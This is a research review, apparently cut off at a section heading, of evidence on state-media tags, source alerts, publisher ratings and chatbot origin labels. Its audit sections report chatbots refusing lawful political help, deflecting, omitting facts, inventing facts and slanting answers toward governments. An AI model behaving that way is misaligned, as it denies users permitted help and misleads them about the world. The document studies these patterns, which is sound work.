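Across the three state-media groups, belief in false tweets averaged 1.96, slightly higher than without any label. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated the tags' effect at +0.031 points (95% confidence interval −0.028 to +0.091). Any reduction in belief was therefore probably smaller than 0.03 points, compared with 0.19 for fact-check labels. The tags also had no significant effect on belief in true tweets or on trust in the *Global Times*.

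Participants rated the false tweets as "not very accurate" even without labels, which left little room for ratings to fall. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the fact-check labels did lower the ratings.

The state-media tags did not improve discernment, while the fact-check labels widened the gap in belief between true and false tweets by about 0.2 points. But the fact-check labels had a large advantage because they appeared only on tweets that someone had already found to be false, so anyone who noticed and believed them was bound to improve. The state-media tag appeared on both true and false tweets, and a reader who took it as a strong warning would have doubted both. Fact-check labels also require someone to check each claim, whereas one decision about an outlet covers everything it publishes.

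Betzer and colleagues mainly blame the tag's design, since people can't react to a tag they haven't seen. A rough calculation suggests that the design is only part of the explanation. People in the fact-check group were about 49 percentage points more likely to report seeing a fact-check label than people who saw no labels. If those extra people produced the whole 0.193-point fall in belief, they lowered their ratings by about 0.39 points on average. The corresponding difference for the Serbia tag was about 20 percentage points. If that tag had worked equally well on the people who noticed it, average belief would have fallen by about 0.08 points. The confidence interval for the tag's effect runs from −0.025 to +0.119, which rules out a fall of that size.

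The calculation uses recall as a measure of noticing, though the two aren't quite the same. It is also less conclusive for the tag without a country, because the predicted fall of just under 0.06 is barely consistent with the data. Still, people who noticed the state-media tag probably reacted less to it than others did to a fact-check, which isn't surprising because the word "false" needs no interpretation.

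### Where labels did seem to work

Nassetta and Gross found effects on opinion as well as knowledge. The RT video in their July experiment accused elite media of inventing stories about Russian interference in the 2020 election. People who watched it without a notice trusted outlets like CNN and NBC 5% less than people who watched the birdwatching film. When the notice appeared inside the video frame, viewers' trust was indistinguishable from that of the birdwatching group. With YouTube's own notice, trust was between these two levels.

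The evidence that YouTube's own notice reduced the video's effect is weak. The effect was statistically significant without a label (p < 0.05) and narrowly missed significance with YouTube's notice (p = 0.08), but the two effects could be almost the same size. To test the notice, we would need to know whether people who saw it differed significantly from people who watched the same video without it, and the published comparisons are with the birdwatchers.

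YouTube's notice also lowered people's trust in news from social media in general and in outlets they don't often come across. Some of that caution may be sensible, but it applies to true and false reports alike.

*Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* (Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck, 2021) found larger effects on belief. In October 2020, days before the US presidential election, the researchers showed 1,483 Americans a political post based on real disinformation. Democrats saw a post accusing Republicans of suppressing votes, and Republicans saw one accusing Democrats of voter fraud. For some participants, a prominent warning symbol beside the post identified the account as belonging to the Russian government or to an unnamed foreign government. Participants then said whether they thought the information was true.

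The alerts' effect on the probability of calling the post true depended on the party and the platform:

| Participants | "Foreign government" alert | "Russian government" alert |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats on Twitter | −26.4% | −23.2% |
| Republicans on Twitter | −16.8% | −8.3% |
| Democrats on Facebook | no significant effect | −18.6% |
| Republicans on Facebook | no significant effect | no significant effect |

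The Twitter figures are imprecise because participants saw a post from whichever platform they preferred, and most preferred Facebook. According to the study's *Experimental conditions and subjects appendix*, the six Facebook groups had between 156 and 185 people each, 1,057 in all. The Twitter groups had only about 70 each, and the group of Republicans who saw no alert had just 54. With groups that small, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages is close to 20 points. The alerts also look most effective where the samples are smallest, which is a little worrying.

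The labels' visibility accounts for much of the difference between these findings. Twitter's real tag was small and grey, few users recalled it, and people's beliefs didn't change. The notice inside the video frame and the warning symbol were hard to miss, and both seemed to have effects. The Facebook experiments fit this pattern too, since the label worked only on people who noticed it.

But the studies differ in more than visibility. The alerts in Arnold and colleagues' study revealed that an account had posed as an ordinary user, whereas a state-media tag describes an outlet that publishes under its own name. Some readers may have been reacting to the deception more than to Russia, which would also explain why the alert worked without naming a country. Timing could matter too, because the posts in Arnold's study were about election fraud in the last weeks of a campaign, while the tweets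 about Taiwan, Serbia and world politics in Betzer's study would have stirred fewer Americans. Visibility also can't explain why Republicans on Facebook ignored an alert that Republicans on Twitter apparently heeded.

Neither study with prominent labels included true posts from the same sources, so a label that made people distrust every post would have appeared to work. Betzer and colleagues recommend the missing experiment, which would put a large, clear state-media label on a mixture of true and false posts.

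### After the label is out of sight

Most of these experiments measured belief within minutes. Shen, Shoenberger and colleagues (2025) asked participants again after a delay in *Effects of state-sponsored political posts on perceived credibility and persuasion*. Participants at first found political posts from state-controlled media less credible and less persuasive than posts from a non-governmental organisation, but the difference later shrank. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, and the usual explanation is that people remember a claim for longer than its source.

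The comparison with an NGO makes the size of the label's own effect uncertain. Part of the initial gap may have come from people's good opinion of the NGO, and that could have faded too.

Impressions of a source can last if they are strong enough. *When do sources persuade* describes an experiment in which researchers presented an invented news outlet as more credible to some people than to others. The difference in trust was still detectable up to ten days later, but there was only "some evidence" that higher credibility made the outlet's opinion pieces more persuasive. A label that changes how much people trust a source may therefore have less effect on whether they believe what it publishes.

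### Publisher names and reliability ratings

State-media labels apply the broader idea that people will judge news better if they can see who published it. *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (Dias, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) tested this idea with real headlines, half true and half false. Some participants saw no publisher, some saw the website's name in small grey text as on Facebook, and some saw a large banner with the publisher's logo. The gap between belief in true and false headlines was about the same in every group. A second experiment with 1,845 people compared the grey text with the banner and again found no difference.

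A banner is hard to overlook, so this result needs another explanation. Dias and colleagues found one by asking some people how much they trusted each publisher, and others how accurate its headlines seemed with no publisher shown. The two sets of answers were closely correlated (0.73). Headlines from less trusted publishers tended to seem less accurate, so seeing the publisher's name added little to what readers had already guessed.

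A publisher's name should matter only when it conflicts with the headline, and a further experiment with 2,007 people found this pattern. Naming a distrusted publisher made plausible headlines less believable, and naming a trusted one made implausible headlines more believable. The name had little effect when a distrusted publisher was paired with an implausible headline or a trusted publisher with a plausible one.

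A source label may be less useful than it seems when a disreputable site publishes something that sounds true. Dias and colleagues checked 120 plausible headlines from hyperpartisan and fake-news sites. They found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained some falsehood, and they couldn't settle the other 21. Doubting all of them because of the publisher would have meant rejecting nearly two true headlines for each one known to contain a falsehood. Readers had already filtered out most of the implausible stories, and the rest were more accurate than the sites' reputation would suggest.

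A publisher's name alone leaves readers to judge the publisher's reliability themselves. NewsGuard's browser extension adds a rating, with a green shield beside sources it rates reliable and a red one beside those it doesn't. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) encouraged a randomly chosen group of participants to install the extension and compared them with the rest after three to four weeks in the summer of 2020.

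At the end of the study, 3,337 people judged ten widely shared claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six of them false and four true. The extension made no detectable difference to belief in either kind, and the sample was large enough to rule out even small average effects. The extension also didn't change trust in the media or, among the 968 people whose browsing the researchers could track, the average quality of the news they read.

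Many participants may have barely seen the shields. The typical person spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, and more than 65% of those tracked hadn't visited a single unreliable news site in the weeks before the study. The survey questions also covered claims with no shield beside them, so they measured whether weeks of ratings had changed people's beliefs overall. A shield might still affect how someone reads the article next to it.

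The tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets did seem to improve. Their average reliability score rose by 5.4% during the study and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free ratings ended. Aslett and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis either, but it makes sense that ratings would most help people who read unreliable sources.

### From posts to chatbot answers

People on social media come across outlets they never chose and may not recognise. A chatbot user has usually chosen the product and knows its name, so an origin label may add as little as a logo banner did to a headline. The label may add more when another company has built the model into its own product. If that company had hidden the model's origin, the label would resemble the alerts that revealed accounts to be foreign, and users might react about as strongly.

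Most of Betzer's participants missed the tag even though they saw one tweet at a time. Chatbot users also see one answer at a time, but small grey text below an answer would probably be noticed no more often. A sentence in the answer itself would be the closest equivalent to putting the notice inside the video frame.

Readers could often guess that a headline was dubious, but few wrong chatbot answers are likely to seem implausible, because chatbots write fluently about everything and people often ask them about things they don't know. By the reasoning of Dias and colleagues, a label naming a distrusted maker could therefore reduce belief in chatbot answers a lot. If the model is usually right, most of the answers that people came to doubt would be right ones.

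The fading that Shen and colleagues observed matters less when a user acts on an answer immediately, as with a recipe or a line of code, than when they repeat a historical fact a month later, having forgotten which chatbot supplied it.

Unlike the reader of a tweet, a chatbot user can also ask what the label means. Someone who sees "This model follows Chinese government rules on political content" could ask whether those rules affected the answer about 1989. That might help users understand the label and judge whether it is relevant, which many readers of the state-media tags seem not to have done. But the reply would come from the same model under the same rules, so the user would do better to ask a different model the original question.

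## How much does a model's origin tell you about its answers?

A provenance label can improve calibration only if a model's origin predicts something about its answers. Researchers have tested this by asking models from different countries the same questions. Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics, or distort their answers, far more often than American models do. On most other subjects, the maker's country predicts much less, and some slants in American models depend on the language of the question or on which company built the model.

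### Chinese models on Chinese politics

In January 2025, ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that made it famous abroad, NewsGuard published an early audit of its chatbot. In *Chinese Chatbot Phenom is a Disinformation Machine*, Wang, Sadeghi and Lin (2025) tested the chatbot on 15 false claims: five Chinese, five Russian and five Iranian. It advanced the false claim in 35% of its answers. In 60%, it took the Chinese government's point of view, sometimes when the question hadn't mentioned China. None of ten Western chatbots took that government's point of view, but Wang and colleagues tested them on only three of the claims.

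DeepSeek looked more like other chatbots in an earlier NewsGuard test. Asked about ten false claims then circulating online, it repeated the falsehood 30% of the time, which The Decoder's *Deepseek chatbot fails fact-checking test just like other chatbots* describes as in line with its Western rivals. It stood out for dodging 53% of the questions and correcting the false claim only 17% of the time.

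Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* covers more ground but gives no rates and includes no Western models for comparison. The group gave DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. All three followed Beijing's position on the political system and territorial claims, and switching from Chinese to English, French or Japanese made almost no difference.

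The most careful comparison is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in up to 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while the American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Refusals were less common in English, but language affected refusal rates much less than the model's origin did.

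Those rates are high partly because Pan and Xu drew their questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. On the 30 least sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller, which is evidence that the Chinese models weren't simply weaker or more cautious in general. The pattern is consistent with companies complying with regulation, though Pan and Xu say they can't establish the cause from their data.

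The sixfold spread among the Chinese models matters for labels too. "Made in China" would have looked the same on BaiChuan and on ChatGLM.

### Refusals, official lines and omissions

Users can easily tell when a chatbot refuses to answer. In *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, Zhang (2025) asked five chatbots how many people died in the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie refused to answer, while ChatGPT and Claude gave ranges of estimates. The student in this report's opening example might well have got no answer from a Chinese chatbot. When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, several scientists' names appeared, but the whole answer vanished when it reached the letters "Liu", the start of the name of Liu Xiaobo, a human rights defender who won the Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention. However, a user may not be able to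 tell why a chatbot refused, since models also refuse for ordinary safety reasons.

An official line is easy to recognise if it sounds like a press release. Qwen called reports of camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation", and Ernie blamed "forces hostile against China". It is harder to recognise in a calm answer on a subject that doesn't seem political. For example, *DeepSeek for healthcare* (2026) describes a case study in which DeepSeek was asked about the Chinese government's past failures in public health and replied that it was important to focus on achievements.

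Readers are unlikely to notice an omission unless they already know what is missing. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet according to law. It left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another model made up facts instead, describing Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu point out that such answers do little harm to people who are only testing the model but may misinform people who want to learn something.

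Labels would therefore help most with omissions, but audits mostly measure refusals because they are easier to count. A model that refuses often can still be fairly accurate when it answers. BaiChuan refused more than any other model, yet only about 8% of its answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models and about 22% for DeepSeek.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese models deflected 2% of political requests made in English and 23% of those made in Chinese, for instance by pointing the user to official channels. Counting only outright refusals would have made the models seem more helpful in Chinese than they were.

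### Slants in American and European models

American models also treat countries differently. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two mundane policies from 0 to 100: a shared platform for customs paperwork and another for reporting cyberattacks. He changed only the name of the power said to support the policy.

| Model | US support | EU support | Chinese support | Russian support |
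|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, asked to justify its score | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Some of this may be sound judgment, since a country might reasonably hesitate to share cyberattack reports with Russia. Chupilkin objects that the models make the adjustment unprompted and that their answers don't show how much it counts. The experiment is small, with ten runs for each combination of policy and supporter, but a reader who saw only the numbers could not detect the slant. The last row is also a problem for origin labels, because a short request for reasons was enough to make the Chinese model score like the American ones.

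American models can also favour the Chinese government. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers into one language and asked nine research assistants which answer in each pair was more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by chance.

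Waight and colleagues trace this mainly to training data, which includes a lot of text that the Chinese state wrote or arranged. They also found that, across 37 other countries, the less free a country's press was, the more ChatGPT and Claude favoured its government when answering in that country's language. According to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the pattern also holds for the much newer GPT-5.5. A "Made in the US" label would not alert a Vietnamese speaker to this pattern.

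Models from companies in the same country differ too. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated how positive its own description was. The ratings varied with the model's region of origin and the language used, but also among models from the same country. Among American models, Google's Gemini described people associated with progressive causes more positively than the others did, and xAI's Grok did the same for people associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the US and Europe, and Baidu's model to China and Russia. The answers date from late 2024, so these particular rankings may have changed.

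Some American and European restrictions show up as refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in several languages and found that Google's safety filters gave the Gemini app a clearly higher overall refusal rate. Claude and GPT refused most often in Chinese, while the model from the French company Mistral refused most often in Arabic. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian. Companies can also change a chatbot's political behaviour suddenly. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI admitted a software change had steered Grok towards a particular political topic.

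Home bias may be fairly common among models. Loaiza (2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom around the world with a human benchmark. The models rated most countries below the benchmark, but five of the six rated their home country higher than this overall tendency would predict.

### Where origin made little difference

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, such as displacing a boss. It detected no effect of the developer's country on how often models refused. Average refusal rates for individual models ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%.

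The two groups may still differ. The estimated odds of refusal were 2.3 times as high for Chinese models (p = 0.067), and 24 models may be too few to distinguish a real difference of that size from chance when models from the same country vary so much. The gap was also wider on requests about power than on control requests.

The evidence against a home-country slant is better. Martorell and colleagues swapped the nationalities of the person asking and the person who would lose power. American and Chinese models were both somewhat more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others, and the researchers found no sign that the two groups differed in this. Someone who expected models to favor their developer's country would have been wrong about the American ones.

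Other studies found similar surprises:

- *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) asked four models to rate world leaders. The study found that DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, but it rated France's Emmanuel Macron higher still. Mistral was no kinder to Macron than the others were.
- AIRI, a Russian research institute, showed models rival national accounts of disputed events. Russian and Chinese models often preferred the American account, and one version of Qwen tended to favour Britain's account of its nineteenth-century trade conflict with China.
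- *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) looked at which language models favour when information in different languages conflicts. Eastern and Western models both tended to favour Chinese and disfavour Russian, though the Eastern models did so more strongly.

A likely reason is that developers everywhere train on much of the same web text. Models would then differ mainly on subjects where a government or company has intervened.

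### Origin and topic together

Suppose that Model A slants 60% of its answers on topics sensitive to its home state and 2% of its other answers. Model B slants 5% and 2%. Sensitive topics make up 3% of what people ask. These figures are invented, but they show why audits can find a huge effect of origin while most users never notice one. Out of 1,000 questions, the expected numbers of slanted answers are:

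| | 30 sensitive questions | 970 other questions | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 (60%) | 19.4 (2%) | 37.4 (3.7%) |
| Model B | 1.5 (5%) | 19.4 (2%) | 20.9 (2.1%) |

Knowing a model's origin does little to help a user spot slanted answers unless the user also considers the topic. Overall, the risk of a slanted answer is 3.7% with Model A and 2.1% with Model B. A user who doubted every answer from Model A because of its origin would doubt about 963 sound answers to avoid 37 slanted ones. On the sensitive questions alone, the risk is 60% with Model A and 5% with Model B. A user who doubted only Model A's 30 answers to those questions would catch 18 slanted answers and wrongly doubt 12 sound ones.

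Knowing the topic is also less informative if you don't know the origin. Someone who knew that a question was sensitive, but not which of the two models had answered it, would estimate the risk at 32.5%, which overstates it for Model B and understates it for Model A.

The overall figures depend heavily on who is asking. For a journalist covering Model A's home country, sensitive topics might make up 30% of questions instead of 3%. The overall risk would then be 19.4% with Model A and 2.9% with Model B, and choosing a model by origin alone would start to make sense.

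Liu and colleagues measured a similar pattern. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China and 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy. American models refused 22.9% and 0%, respectively. Kimi, a Chinese model, drew up a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but wouldn't help with the same petition in Chinese cities.

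Liu and colleagues also tested more broadly whether Chinese models were especially likely to refuse political requests as opposed to other harmful ones. The estimated difference was 18.4 percentage points, but it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when they left out two of the four American models. The effect of origin was obvious when they instead varied the topic directly.

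Readers might guess the sensitive topics wrongly, though. In the same experiment, Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government and 41.7% of requests to express criticism of it. A notice about "criticism of the Chinese government" would not cover the refusals to help organise support.

Chinese models' answers about other countries are also affected. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The models mostly answered questions about food or geography normally, except on Taiwan, where Qwen introduced the local cuisine by asserting that the island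 belongs to China.

On the ten most affected topics, these were the shares of answers in which material about China substantially displaced the country in question:

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

CEIAS concludes that the topic set off these diversions and that the country hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues found that the country mattered enormously, but they counted refusals, and an answer that drifts from Australia to Beijing isn't a refusal, so the two findings need not conflict. The CEIAS results are less secure because the study ran each question only once in each language, used Claude to score the answers, and tested no Western models.

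Refusals also extend to countries other than China, at least in newer models. In *Cross-National Audit*, Waight and colleagues reran their 37-country test, which did not include China, on recent models. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

Some slants may have no clear topic. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) measured how models favour one country over another and found that the bias was broad, not concentrated in politically charged scenarios. The four Chinese developers' models also differed in which countries they favoured China over. Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China over Japan and the US, while Baichuan 2 favoured it only over Venezuela and Indonesia. If a label named one topic for a bias like this, it would falsely reassure readers about every other topic.

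### What counts as a model's origin?

So far, "origin" has meant the company that trained the model and the country where that company is based. Many products have a more complicated history, and what a label-writer can verify depends on which part of that history matters.

**Models that others have fine-tuned.** Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it can add or remove a slant. Waight and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an American model, on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. A "Made in the US" label would still have been true of the original model. *It's the humans, not the data* likewise traces geopolitical bias to the later stages of training. However, CEIAS describes a study that found censorship in copies of DeepSeek-R1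 running on users' own machines, so restrictions can survive a change of host. A label can name the original model and the company that altered it, if both are on record, but someone has to test the altered version to find out whether a slant has survived.

**Models sold under another name.** GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists, runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and Pan and Xu cite it as a product that could pass on Chinese censorship without its users realising. The seller knows which model it bought or downloaded and can prove it with a contract or technical records. Outsiders mostly have to trust the seller. Comparing the product's answers with those of a suspected original gives them a strong hint at best, because fine-tuning and hidden instructions change the answers.

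**Automatic routers.** A router is software that sends each question to one of several models, often to save money. One conversation may therefore have several origins, and a fixed label on the product would be wrong for some of the answers. The company running the router can record which model it used each time and print the name beside the answer. An accurate label may also have to name the company hosting the model. CEIAS reached its four models through OpenRouter, a service that can send requests for the same model to different hosts. CEIAS warns that these hosts may add their own instructions or run altered versions, and that the same prompt doesn't always get the same answer by another route.

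Training a model on a rival's outputs, a practice called distillation, became a matter of dispute between the US and China in 2026. A Chinese company might train its model partly on an American model's answers, and the result could combine American habits with Chinese restrictions. The label-writer can verify who trained the model but usually not whose answers were used, because only the developer has the training data and it may prefer not to say. Similar behaviour doesn't prove that one model was trained on another. DeepSeek's lower scores for Chinese and Russian policies in Chupilkin's experiment could have come from an American model's answers or from the English-language web.

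Many chatbots search the web and write their answers from what they find. An American model can therefore repeat a Chinese or Russian state outlet's account of an event, and a label giving the model's origin would mislead readers about where that account came from. This is the easiest case to check if the chatbot lists its sources. The label-writer can compare the links with a list of state-controlled outlets and mark any matches, much as Twitter marked accounts. Readers would then learn something about that particular answer, which they can't learn from a label on the model.

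However, text from state media also appears on many other sites. Waight and colleagues searched a large public collection of Chinese-language web text, of the kind developers use for training, and found more than 3.1 million documents that closely matched state-coordinated articles. Only 12% came from a known government or news site. Search results may contain a larger share of official sites than a bulk collection does, but a label based only on web addresses would probably still miss many of the copies.

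## What happens when people are told an answer comes from an AI, or from a Chinese or American one?

An origin label could help people if they use it to doubt a Chinese model on Chinese politics but not on everything else. In experiments so far, telling people that a chatbot is Chinese, or that an AI wrote a text, has mostly changed what they say about the source and has changed their opinions about the subject much less. In the few experiments that included both good and bad content, labels either didn't change how well people told the two apart or made them worse at it.

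### One chatbot, two nationalities

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports the most direct test of an origin label. In April 2026, 403 American adults debated a chatbot. Some first read that it was "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, and the rest read that it was "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o, so any difference between the groups had to come from what they had read about the chatbot.

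Each participant rated their agreement with either a political statement (some government surveillance is necessary for national security) or a non-political one (social media makes people stupid). The chatbot then argued the opposite side for three rounds, and the participant rated the statement again. On a 100-point scale where higher is closer to the chatbot's position, the average rating rose from 25.4 to 35.8 (d = 0.59, or a bit over half a standard deviation). Most people still disagreed with the chatbot afterwards, but less firmly.

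The chatbot's supposed nationality made no detectable difference to that shift. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there isn't one, so Liu and colleagues added two checks. The first was an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out differences large enough to matter. It ruled out a difference of more than 0.28 standard deviations. The second was a Bayes factor, which came out at 12, meaning the data were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one.

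In the transcripts, too, participants moved towards the chatbot's position at the same pace in both groups and conceded points about equally often. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, and the proportions were similar for the two nationalities. People with a defensive belief in their own nation's greatness were harder to persuade, but they resisted the American chatbot as much as the Chinese one.

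Participants did notice the label, though. Before the debate, they reported less "human-like trust" (which covers whether a model seems honest and well-meaning) in the Chinese model than in the American one (d = 0.26), but rated the two equally competent. They seem to have doubted the Chinese model's motives and still listened to it.

### How far the result reaches

Liu and colleagues conclude that origin labels alone may offer weak protection against foreign influence through chatbots. The experiment supports this, but less strongly than the Bayes factor suggests. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the margin of 0.28 standard deviations is about 5 points on the attitude scale, or nearly half the total shift. So a Chinese label probably doesn't halve a chatbot's persuasiveness, but the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

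The evidence for "no effect" is weakest on the political topic, where the label seems most likely to matter. The Bayes factor there was only 3.5, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.1.

Liu and colleagues also excluded 40 of 443 people from the analysis because they couldn't recall the chatbot's name or country, so everyone who remained had noticed the label. This is reasonable for studying how people use the information once they have it. On a real product, many users would overlook a small notice, so the average effect would presumably be even smaller.

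But such exclusions can make the groups less comparable. The message counts imply that 222 people remained in the Chinese group and 181 in the American one. If the groups started out about equal, most of the people who forgot were in the American group, perhaps because Americans don't find an American chatbot unusual.

Every participant saw one label or the other, so the experiment can't show how either compares with no label, which is what a regulator would want to know. Both introductions were also flattering, calling the model state-of-the-art and crediting it to American or Chinese innovation. A bare label under an answer, such as "Model made by a company in China", might seem more like a warning.

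Neither topic had much to do with China. People had no particular reason to discount a Chinese chatbot's views on whether social media makes people stupid, so ignoring the label was arguably the right response. Liu and colleagues say the label might matter more if the chatbot argued about Taiwan or trade, where its home country has something to gain. They add that the chatbot was always polite, and that people might think more about its origin if it pressured them or made false claims. The invented brands are another limitation, since people have heard things about DeepSeek that they couldn't have heard about ZhengheAI.

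The experiment measured persuasion, not accuracy. The chatbot moved both supporters and opponents of surveillance partly away from their initial views, so a change of view counts as neither learning nor error, and the results can't be used to calculate discernment. Liu and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment in which telling people that a chatbot was politically biased did make it less persuasive.

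### Trust in real Chinese and American chatbots

Outside the US, the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, which can't separate a model's nationality from everything else about it. The Next Web reports that in a 2026 Public First poll across many countries, people trusted models from their own country most, followed by those from Japan, with the US just behind. China drew both strong trust and strong distrust, even though people thought it led on capability. Among non-Americans, 19% said they didn't trust an American model. An origin label would evidently mean different things to different readers, and a Chinese label would reassure some of them.

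*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. On a five-point scale, respondents rated DeepSeek only slightly above ChatGPT for competence and reliability (3.58 against 3.50, d = 0.13). The gap was larger for emotional trust, which includes willingness to share feelings and a sense that the chatbot will be supportive (3.44 against 3.18, d = 0.38).

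Both gaps depended on how much people trusted the government, particularly its handling of AI:

| Trust in government institutions | Emotional trust in DeepSeek | Emotional trust in ChatGPT | DeepSeek's competence | ChatGPT's competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (one standard deviation below average) | 3.20 | 3.11 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| High (one standard deviation above average) | 3.68 | 3.25 | 3.81 | 3.62 |

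DeepSeek's competence doesn't depend on whether its user trusts the government, so unless the two groups ask for different things, at least one of them is misjudging the chatbots. This looks similar to what happened with state-media labels, where readers adjusted their trust according to how they felt about the country.

The survey can't show that nationality caused any of this. DeepSeek and ChatGPT are different products, and users in mainland China generally need a workaround to reach ChatGPT. The survey also ran from February to April 2025, just after DeepSeek became famous.

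Some users seem to weigh an AI's origin differently depending on the subject. For Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular users of AI in Shanghai in early 2025. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese tools, often because they felt the tools shared their values or kept their data in the country. But several used different tools for different subjects. A lawyer said that Chinese chatbots gave template answers about the government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT offered specific criticisms. A graduate student used DeepSeek to keep personal information from the US government, but complained about the university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out.

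Both choices make sense, but only the lawyer's reason concerned the quality of the answers. The student was choosing who might read the question. A label meant to improve calibration would have to encourage choices like the lawyer's.

The lawyer had also asked both chatbots the same question and compared the answers, which most Americans who saw a "Chinese" label would never have done. The interviews show that a user can distrust a model on one topic and rely on it for the rest, but twenty interviews in one city can't establish how common it is to switch chatbots by topic.

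### When the label only says "AI"

Researchers have tested authorship labels far more than origin labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans each read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label.

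The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but it didn't reduce the effect. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +2.0). This result is more precise than the one for ZhengheAI, and it suggests the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the messages' effect. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

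The AI label did slightly worse than the human label, but the difference was not significant. Older participants were an exception, reacting about 3 points more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. But a law requiring companies to label AI text would leave most human text unlabelled, so comparing the AI label with no label is more relevant to policy.

Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the messages' style may explain why labeling them as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. GPT-4o argued from evidence and expert opinion, which people may find convincing whatever the source. The word "expert" in the label could also have helped.

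Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, did find that a label made people rate an article as less accurate. Their sample was unusually good because they drew 3,861 British adults at random from postal addresses, while most such studies rely on volunteers from online panels. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, it ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a small icon.

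That sentence lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people slightly less interested in the policy. It had no significant effect on their support for universal basic income or their general worry about misinformation.

The experiment took place in mid-2024, when many people in Britain had barely heard of generative AI. Wang and colleagues first gave half the participants a short explanation of it, which mentioned that news organisations had begun to use it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points among these participants, compared with 0.24 among the rest. If unfamiliarity caused most of the penalty, the penalty may be smaller now. The label also named ChatGPT, so it was partly an origin label, and some readers may have been reacting to that product.

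### Why ratings move and opinions don't

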